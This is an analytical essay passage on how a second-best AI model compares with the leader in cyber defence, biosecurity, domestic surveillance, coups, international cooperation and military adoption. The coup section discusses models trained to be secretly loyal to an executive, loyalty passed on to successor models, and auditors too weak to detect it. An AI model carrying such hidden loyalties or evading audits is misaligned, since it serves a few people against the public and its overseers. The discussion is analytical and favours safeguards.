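The multiplier of 3 comes from an old rule of thumb about ground combat, and AI has no established equivalent. Even in ground combat, the rule applies only at the point where the attacker tries to break through. An attacker with no more troops than the defender can outnumber the defender three to one at that point by massing troops there while the defender guards the whole border. Using d = 3 for an entire war may therefore exaggerate the defender's advantage.

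The formula also assumes that a side's strength is proportional to whatever is doubling, such as its AI's time horizon. If strength grows only with the square root of the time horizon, the lead needed at d = 3 rises from 6.3 to 12.7 months.

Real contests have no sharp line between certain defeat and certain victory. If we put the defender's multiplied strength into Tullock's formula, a ratio of d gives the attacker only an even chance. With d = 3 and a four-month doubling time, an attacker needs a lead of 8.9 months at m = 5, or 19 months at m = 1, to win nine times out of ten.

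Another assumption is that both sides put new AI to use equally quickly. If the defender takes two months longer than the attacker, the lead the attacker needs falls from 6.3 months to 4.3.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The formula also treats d as a constant. Under Lynn-Jones's definition, if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, it must need $6 million to defeat one who spends $2 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that this is often wrong. In their models, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

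Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose a border has ten points where an attacker might strike, each with room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can. If each side has one unit, the attacker puts its whole unit at a single point, meets a tenth of a unit, and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through, and with four, 0.8. With five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than one. Once the defender has five or more units, even a much larger attacking army would fail.

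An attacker's early success depends on surprise. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, Allied deception led Germany to spread its forces over many possible landing sites. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) lists hiding versus finding as one of the four. If AI helped a defender find an invasion force before it struck, the defender could mass its troops in the right place and might hold out with far fewer of them.

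Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, each side finds flaws at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

zero days. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws.

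| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days if the attacker finds as many | Zero days if the attacker finds twice as many, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A better search doubles the attacker's zero days when the defender finds half the flaws or fewer. When the defender finds 90 flaws, a better search gives the attacker only one more zero day. But one may be all the attacker needs, so the defender isn't safe until it has found almost all the flaws.

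Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever full cover makes a point safe, the defender eventually has enough resources to cover every point fully, and an attacker can exploit any gap before then. They doubt that missile defences could ever provide full cover, but think that large swarms of defensive drones might.

### Searching for flaws before attackers do

Software defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can search their own code before releasing it, and AI companies can give them the strongest models first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

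According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. If the better model explains the difference, a browser company with only the older model would have missed most of those flaws, and an attacker with the newer one could have found them. But the two searches covered different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

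The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic has not released enough detail for outsiders to check its claims. In TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, the founder of the security company Intruder argues that restricting access to the best models gives little protection. An Intruder researcher built an automated system with generally available models, and it found and exploited a new flaw in WordPress software. Intruder sells security services, and a single flaw can't show that weaker models find as many as stronger ones. Still, Anthropic agrees that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

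Early access helps defenders most when different models tend to find the same flaws. If defenders have fixed every flaw the leader's model found, and a follower's model finds only those same flaws, the follower gets no zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise conclude that overlap between the two sides' discoveries favours the defender.

Defenders would need to finish patching before the follower catches up. On one test of writing browser exploits, a Chinese open-weight model matched Mythos Preview after about four months. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and organisations typically take about six weeks to install patches. At those speeds, most defenders could close a given flaw in about two months, well within that four-month head start.

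The number of flaws is a bigger problem. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside experts had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some of them unreviewed, to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629. It calls human review the slowest step. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to send reports more slowly.

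Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the project is overwhelming maintainers with unimpressive findings. He found 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic sent him and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

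A model that finds even more flaws would do little to clear this backlog. For a defender, control over the code can matter more than having the best AI. Companies that could change their own code used a weaker, generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers are known to have patched less than a third as many in nearly seven months of Project Glasswing.

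### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects only the computers that install it, and it shows attackers the flaw that remains in the others. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* describes how researchers used Claude Code to study a patch for Drupal, a system for running websites. They had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch came out, although a person had to help when the AI got stuck. The article estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

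Organisations move much more slowly. In a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations in 2025, reported by CyberScoop, the median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited, down from 38 percent. These figures predate Mythos Preview, so they don't show how organisations responded to it.

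During those weeks, an attacker doesn't need the best AI, because the patch has already revealed the flaw. The attacker needs only one way in. If each of a company's 1,000 computers independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being up to date, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is not. An attacker might still be unable to reach that computer or move beyond it. Even immediate patching wouldn't stop attackers who find a flaw before the patch exists. According to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026), a cloud provider saw someone try to exploit new flaws in the programming language PHP four days before the patch came out in October.

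Patching faster has its own risks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration all had outages within a week that month, which may be a sign that rushed patches are breaking systems.

It is less clear how much attackers have gained. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, but attackers exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year showed no growth in exploited flaws from a year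 earlier. The two counts cover different periods and may define exploitation differently, and neither measures the damage from the attacks.

Google's figures fit the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which both sides find more flaws and the attacker benefits. The later part, in which defenders find nearly everything, would require them to fix flaws faster than developers add them. AI makes that harder as well as easier, because it also helps developers write more code, any line of which could contain a new flaw. In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, developers who used AI tools wrote 17 times as many lines of code.

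### Why biology may favour the attacker

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine takes much longer to reach people. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Britain and the United States did not authorise their first vaccines until December, after large trials, and most people waited months more for a dose. Better AI might have sped up the design, but that would have saved only a few days.

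Guiding someone through making a dangerous virus may also take a fixed level of AI capability. If so, a country with the best AI could still be vulnerable to a small group with an old open-weight model. Some defences, such as filtered air and good masks, work against many airborne diseases, so nobody has to predict which one will come. But a country has to install or stockpile them in advance.

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight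 weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one often used in gene therapy.

The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

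The trial is evidence against mid-2025 models giving novices a very large benefit. Those models often got DNA sequences wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time.

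Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The trial can't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who are better at spotting its mistakes, or how much the stronger models of late 2026 would help anyone. It also compared AI with no AI, so it provides no direct evidence about the difference between the best and second-best models.

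A threat can make the leader less safe without making any rival state stronger. Contagious disease may be an example, because it could spread back to the country that released it, which makes it a poor weapon for forcing a rival to do something.

### Where a follower can hold its ground

A follower can best defend itself where it controls what it is defending and has enough resources to cover all of it. Examples are a short border with many troops and an online service whose owner can change the code and update every server the same day. A follower in this position can use a second-best model to remove most of the flaws an attacker would find. It would still be vulnerable to flaws that only the leader's model can find, so the leader's advantage is greatest against the few targets valuable enough to justify an expensive search, such as military networks.

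The leader is most exposed where its defences depend on many slow or independent organisations. A hospital that takes six weeks to install a patch gets little protection from being in the country with the best AI. The same is true of a population waiting for a vaccine. In both cases, a weaker actor's AI only has to be good enough for a particular attack, and the leader can't make itself safe just by training a better model.

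The leader's exposed targets include its AI companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no leading AI company can currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's trained parameters. They cite a five-level security framework, in which the companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A thief would still need the chips and skill to run the model, but a follower with both could erase much of the leader's advantage with one theft.

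## Control of a population compared with rivalry between states

How a government's AI compares with its opponent's matters most when the opponent also has AI. A government that wants to control its own population usually faces people who have nothing comparable, so it mainly needs systems good enough to watch and censor them and to replace the officials and soldiers whose refusal could stop it. A government competing with another state faces an opponent with similar tools, so it has more reason to worry about how its own compare. This contrast doesn't hold where people inside the country have powerful AI too.

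### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used Chinese police forces' purchases of facial recognition to test whether AI helps a government suppress unrest. The paper combined data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats, from a database of events reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Those contracts included 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition companies.

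Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A simple comparison of places with more and less AI could therefore make AI look like a cause of unrest. To avoid this error, the researchers tested whether weather that makes unrest more likely had less effect in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI.

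An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and by more than half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had this effect. The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only in some versions of the analysis.

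Unlike the weather, purchases of police AI are not close to random, so prefectures with more of it may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked whether past unrest, local leaders' career ambitions or changes in police hiring could explain the result, and found no sign that they did. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The police in this study used technology bought no later than 2019, against people who mostly had no AI. That fits the view that a government needs only adequate AI for domestic control. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured how much AI the police bought, not how good it was. A better algorithm might have reduced unrest further. The result for cameras suggests that good data can make an adequate algorithm more useful.

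Domestic control can also improve a country's position against other states. Within two years of a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, AI companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to watch its own people may therefore strengthen its AI industry, although facial recognition may gain more from police data than most AI does.

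### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Language models could extend this surveillance from people's faces to what they write. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 pieces of Chinese text, collected for a language model that would flag politically sensitive material, including complaints about corrupt police. That October, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help draft proposals for monitoring social media. Both cases are evidence that officials or their contractors want such systems, but it is unclear from either how well the systems work or whether they reduce unrest as facial recognition seems to have done.

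The computing needed to screen a population is cheap. A government that screened 5,000 tokens a day, or nearly 4,000 English words, for each of 10 million people would process 50 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, that would cost $5,000 a day. Actual prices can be higher, so the table also uses the output prices that Sinolytics reported for Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table applies each price to every token.

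| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (assumed) | $5,000 | $1.8 million |
| $0.28 (DeepSeek V4 Flash, output) | $14,000 | $5.1 million |
| $25 (Claude Opus 4.8, output) | $1.25 million | $456 million |

Screening is mostly reading, and developers usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, so the figures in the last two rows are probably too high. Even at the DeepSeek price, screening 1.4 billion people would cost about $2 million a day, which a large state could easily afford.

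These sums leave out the instructions the model needs. If it reads each 50-token message separately, with 450 tokens of instructions every time, it processes ten times as many tokens, although it can avoid most of this by reading messages in batches. Speech, images and video would also add tokens. The sums also leave out the work of obtaining the messages, which is hard if people use encrypted apps that the government can neither break into nor ban.

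The largest omission is probably the staff who act on the results. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million people are organising protests, and the model identifies 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, the police receive about 101,000 names a day. If each officer can check 100 names a day, the police need about 1,000 officers to check them all. With a model that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent, they would need about 110.

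The better model saves the government 900 officers, which is useful but hardly decisive for a state that can hire them. A government could also screen messages with a cheap model and use a stronger one to recheck the people it flags. At the Claude Opus 4.8 price, rereading the messages of 101,000 people would cost less than $13,000 a day, if the government had access to such a model. Some governments would skip the recheck and intimidate everyone flagged. With a less accurate model, more innocent people would then suffer and the public might be angrier, but the government wouldn't necessarily have less control.

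People can respond to censorship by using code words, posting images instead of text or meeting in person. The government then needs more capable AI, as an attacker does when defenders patch their software. But ordinary people have no research budget to help them adapt, and a new code word is useful only if enough people understand it, which also makes it easier for the censors to learn.

### Replacing people who might refuse

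A government that uses surveillance to decide whom to arrest still needs people to make the arrests. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. It describes military robots and AI officials that are "singularly loyal", meaning they obey one person or a small group, even when the orders are illegal. A ruler with enough of them would no longer need to persuade soldiers to fire on a crowd or civil servants to carry out a purge.

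Controlling a population with AI requires a high absolute level of capability. Davidson and colleagues describe systems that surpass top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, including robots that can fully replace soldiers, and they stress that the AI of early 2025 was far from this. But once a system is good enough, the existence of a better one elsewhere does little to help the population. A country two years behind the leader could replace its soldiers about two years after the leader could, using AI that was no longer the best in the world.

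Replacing only some people with AI has a weaker effect. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new hires were for desk jobs. Fewer officers on patrol means fewer people who might refuse to break up a protest. But the analysts who read the AI's output can also refuse, or leak it, and a smaller staff may give each of them more influence. The ruler stops depending on such people only when AI does nearly all of the work, including maintaining and supervising the AI itself.

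A ruler also needs AI systems that are built to obey. Davidson and colleagues expect considerable pressure for military and government AI to follow the law. They worry that a head of state could overcome this pressure during a war or another emergency, when there is less time for scrutiny. They also note that laws, orders and ethical norms often conflict, so designers may find it hard to specify what an AI should do when, for example, a president and a court disagree about what is legal.

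### Exclusive access inside a state

A ruler's rivals may include generals, ministers, courts and AI company executives, who may all have AI too. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had access to the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because the others could keep it in check. The danger comes when a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Relative capability therefore matters inside a state for much the same reason as between states.

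They expect fewer people to have access to the best models, for two reasons. The number of leading AI projects may fall as training becomes more expensive, or if a government merges them into one. Access within each project may also shrink. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release those with dangerous military or hacking skills. Once AI can do AI research, a chief executive could use it to replace the researchers who now need access to the best models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it to gain power.

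A short delay in access to new AI could matter a great deal. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research as in the previous three years. If that happened, people who waited four months for access would be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. This is one researcher's forecast about a situation that has never occurred, so it supports the concern but does not establish how large the gap would be.

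Oversight also depends on relative capability. The leader of an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal, so that it appears to serve the public while advancing that leader's interests. If the model helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, eventually to military systems. An auditor whose own AI is much weaker might not detect this loyalty. Davidson and colleagues think detection might remain possible, because auditors could test a model on a very wide range of inputs and examine its internal workings. But both methods require access to the model, which a company could refuse on grounds of secrecy.

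The proposed remedies give the second-best AI an important role. Developers would share capabilities with several independent groups, and armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier. Suppose an army buys its autonomous weapons in equal shares from three suppliers, and one supplier's systems are secretly loyal to its chief executive. The executive then controls a third of the weapons instead of all of them. That may still be enough for a coup, because a few battalions have sometimes succeeded when nobody intervened. The other two suppliers' systems must therefore be able to resist the first, though neither has to match it alone if together they are stronger.

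Some risks remain even if nobody has exclusive access. A president who persuades the army to adopt AI that obeys only the president does not need a better model than anyone else, because the army's weapons are already in place. Having several equally capable AI companies would make it easier to detect hidden loyalties in the army's AI, but would do nothing about loyalties written openly into the contract for it.

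Citizens can also gain from AI, particularly from open-weight models. If a censor uses a known open-weight model, people can run the same model at home and reword a message until it passes. The censor can make this harder by training a private version. Citizens with AI may be able to evade surveillance and organise more easily, but even if their models are as good as the government's, the government still has the cameras, the phone records and police who can arrest them.

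### Relative and absolute gains between states

Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether states care more about their own gains or about how those gains compare with others'. Both sides assume anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can enforce their agreements. In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane argued that international institutions could still help states cooperate if each would be better off. This argument treats a state's interest as its absolute gain.

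Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the institutionalists had misunderstood anarchy. Because nobody protects states from one another, a partner that gains more today may become a more dangerous enemy tomorrow. A state may therefore turn down a deal that would benefit it. One way to write this idea is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, U is how much the state values the deal, and k is how much it cares about the gap. Suppose an agreement to share AI research is worth 6 to the follower and 10 to the leader. At k = 0, the follower values it at the full 6. At k = 1 the value falls to 2, and above k = 1.5 the follower refuses. We would expect k to be low between allies and high between the United States and China.

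*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) changed the question from what states want to what constrains them. In Powell's model, states care about relative gains when their circumstances let a rival use its gains against them. That depends heavily on how much harm a state would suffer by fighting. If the harm would be small, a state that has gained more can profitably attack, so its partner has reason to refuse the deal. Cooperation becomes possible when the harm would be large, because a relative gain is then much harder to exploit.

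For example, suppose two states each hold half of a territory worth 100, and the winner of a war would take all of it. An agreement on AI would give the follower a benefit worth 6 but raise the leader's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. If each side would lose 5 by fighting, the leader can expect 55 from attacking (60 − 5), which is more than the 50 it already holds. The follower could then expect 35 from the war (40 − 5), and this loss of 15 outweighs the benefit of 6. If each side would lose 30 by fighting, the leader can expect only 30 from attacking, so it stays at peace and the follower can keep its 6.

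On this account, Grieco is right when a state could gain more than it would lose by fighting and the gains from cooperation have military uses. If either condition fails, the institutionalists are right. AI could produce either situation. Cheap drones and cyberattacks might reduce the losses from fighting, while a cure for a disease would give neither side much military advantage. A state might therefore reasonably share medical AI with a rival while keeping its cyber research secret.

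Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found a second condition, the number of competitors. Concern for relative gains can block cooperation between two states, but it matters much less when there are more, because a state that refuses to cooperate with one rival can fall behind everyone else. Suppose a state cares only about how its gain compares with the others' average gain. In a world of two states, a deal that gives each 10 is worth nothing to either. Add nine states that gain nothing, and the same deal is worth 9 to each partner, because the other ten states gain only 1 on average.

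The current contest in AI is closer to the two-state case, since the leading companies are in the United States and China. This is less favourable to cooperation than a contest among five or six countries close to the frontier. But if the two leaders refuse every agreement with each other, each may lose ground to countries that do cooperate, at least in fields where those countries can compete.

Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. A joint pause in AI development could be one. If both sides stop for six months, neither gains on the other, but if only one stops, the other gains six months. A state that cared only about its relative position would have nothing to lose from a pause it could verify,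 but would fear one it couldn't. If each side would rather pause than race because it fears its own AI, the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement should be easier.

A later paper, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), objects that the whole distinction "obscures more than it reveals". It gives the example of a 1993 agreement between China and India that reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. The better relations that followed benefited both countries, but the division of the land was always relative, because any land one side held was land the other did not. Similarly, AI can make two countries richer without strengthening either one's position in a dispute over an island.

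Powell's condition also helps to explain the danger of a coup. A small advantage within a country can matter more than the same advantage between two well-armed states if someone can seize power with few losses, for example because they already command most of the robots. How much a side would lose by using its advantage may therefore matter more than whether its opponent is foreign.

### Foreign backers and powerful companies

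Domestic control can become an international contest if a foreign state helps the opposition. A government's AI may be good enough to monitor its own people, yet fail once a foreign backer gives the opposition a model that can find flaws in the surveillance system. The government could still arrest people, but might no longer be able to identify its opponents. The opposition doesn't have to develop the model itself, and its backer may be the state with the world's most capable AI.

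Replacing soldiers with robots adds to this exposure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack can disable a country's forces or give the attacker control of them. A ruler who has automated the army no longer has to fear that soldiers will refuse orders, but a state with better hacking AI could take over the machines. Automation can therefore make domestic power depend more on how the country's AI compares with the best in the world.

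Foreign states could also interfere with a model before anyone uses it. Davidson and colleagues think major powers will probably have a few insiders in one another's top AI projects, who could help plant secret loyalties in the models. A government that buys its AI abroad faces a similar risk from the supplier. It might reasonably choose a weaker model that its own engineers trained, accepting more errors so that it can be more confident about whom the model serves.

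A company facing its own government is a different kind of mixed case. The company may have the better AI, but the government has the courts, the police and the army, and it can demand access on national security grounds. Beraja and colleagues cite Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder who angered the Chinese Communist Party in 2020, as evidence that even China's most successful entrepreneurs are vulnerable. Alibaba is now one of China's leading AI developers, but advanced AI gives a company little protection from a government that can detain its managers.

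That could change if the company's AI became good enough to defeat the government's forces, or if the company grew much faster than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues describe the second possibility as outgrowing the state, and do not say how likely it is. Suppose a company produces 5 percent of a country's output and grows by 50 percent a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent. It would produce half of the total after about eight years, without breaking any law. The government would have most of that time to tax the company, break it up or take it over, unless it had come to depend on the company's AI to do so.

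## How adoption, production and numbers offset a better model

A better model adds nothing to a country's power until people use it. A country with a worse model may still be stronger if it puts its AI to work sooner than the leader or installs it in far more weapons.

### Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through a whole economy matters more than inventing it. Such a technology, like electricity, has a very wide range of uses. He therefore thinks political leaders are worrying about the wrong part of the AI race. In his account, the larger gains come over decades, as ordinary firms in many industries learn to use the technology. The country where this happens fastest grows fastest, and its economic strength eventually supports its military strength. Earlier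 scholars had expected the country that dominated the newest industries to become the leading power.

One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemicals but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. He attributes this largely to machine tools, which cut metal parts so precisely that one part could replace another. American firms took these methods from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Ding credits this spread to technical schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and to common standards for things such as screw threads.

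The United States also had more land, more people and a larger home market than Germany, so we can't tell from this case how much of its rise came from diffusion. The theory also concerns growth over decades, so it is of little use for judging a capability that gives an advantage within weeks, such as breaking into a rival's networks. It doesn't necessarily favour the follower, either. The Wire China's introduction to an interview with Ding reports his view that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies. If he is right, the country with the best models may also be ahead in using them.

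### What an army needs besides the technology

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, applies similar reasoning to armed forces. To adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits will spread mainly to rich states. A cheap one that requires drastic reorganisation favours flexible newcomers, and a rich state can fall behind.

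Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. A navy had to buy the ship, train pilots and let aircraft replace the battleship's guns as its main weapon. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, yet by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were better at carrier warfare. Cheap drones with AI guidance need much less money but perhaps as much reorganisation, so wealth should be less of an advantage.

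However, organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz measured it in terrorist groups by their age, assuming that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, argue that a group's size would be a better measure. Without an agreed measure, the theory gives only a rough idea of whether the American or the Chinese military will adopt AI faster.

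### AI that speeds up its own adoption

Both theories are based on technologies that people had to install and learn to use. AI might do much of that work itself. It could write the software that connects it to older systems, sort an army's data, draft training manuals and run tests in simulation. Years of delay might then shrink to months, and the leader would be the first to benefit.

The best military evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps American forces process targets. According to an intelligence official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), computer vision raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. A general model can therefore bring a large gain quickly when added to an existing system. But Maven had been in development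 since 2017, and Claude did not speed up that earlier work.

Faster targeting also left other steps as the bottleneck. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day, far fewer than the 5,000 a day that Maven could process. Steckler, a research scholar at GovAI and former army aviation officer, adds that the greater speed and scale of the strikes did not bring strategic success.

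He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. AI could help with several of them. In 2024, for example, the manager of an army AI project complained that the army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a language model could help organise and label it. AI could do much less about Congress, which has repeatedly blocked the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones and spending the money on something better suited to electronic warfare.

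Suppose adoption takes ten years, with four spent on desk work and six on building factories, negotiating budgets and retraining units. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, adoption still takes 6.4 years. The delay would fall much further only if AI could also run the factories and if commanders and politicians let it reorganise the force, and Maven is not evidence that either is close.

### A lead of months and a delay of years

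The long delays suggest that a lead of a few months in AI means little for military power. That conclusion needs an extra assumption. If both armed forces take 36 months to absorb a new capability, a leader that is seven months ahead in the laboratory will also be seven months ahead in the field. The follower gets there first only if

leader's delay − follower's delay > lag

If a follower develops a capability seven months after the leader, but takes 24 months to put it into service while the leader takes 36, the follower has it in service five months earlier. A shorter delay can therefore cancel the leader's head start, but an equal delay on both sides leaves it unchanged.

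Infrequent updates also reduce the advantage of having a better model. Suppose each army replaces its AI every 36 months with the best its country has, on unrelated schedules. If the follower's country is seven months behind, its army would still have the better AI about 32 percent of the time, because it had updated more recently. If both armies updated every six months, the follower's army would never have the better AI. Faster procurement on both sides would therefore make the laboratory lead matter more.

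The delay has varied widely in the United States. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, flew in 2013, a year after the Navy awarded the contract, but was not ready for operations until 2019. The Navy decided to retire it in 2024. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. For example, separate offices managed the Switchblade aircraft and its munition.

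The Pentagon has also moved much faster. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. The company had copied the design from Iran's Shahed. A simple weapon already proven in war by someone else was evidently much easier to adopt than a new kind of force.

The Pentagon is held back by its limited capacity to adopt AI, not by a lack of access to good models. On 1 May 2026 it raised the number of companies authorised to supply frontier AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that the Pentagon did not add the evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise argues that the Air Force's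 success will depend on spreading AI tools through the force rather than on isolated breakthroughs.

Cutting the delay also has drawbacks. The Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine partly because its makers had not tested it against such heavy electronic jamming. Steckler expects a total war with China to remove most of the American obstacles, but he warns that the war might end before factories and training caught up.

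The clearest evidence for China concerns production. Steckler reports that Chinese companies hold more than 80 percent of the world drone market and 90 percent of the American commercial market, and that American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American weapons makers are not allowed to use Chinese components.

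Factories alone don't make an army good at using AI. China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, and they reveal little about programmes that fail, so outsiders may never hear of a failed Chinese equivalent of Replicator, the US drone programme. Chinese soldiers are reportedly training in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. These tactics would be an inexpensive way for a follower to reduce the value of a better model, but the training is not evidence that China adopts AI faster than the United States does.

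### Lanchester's square law

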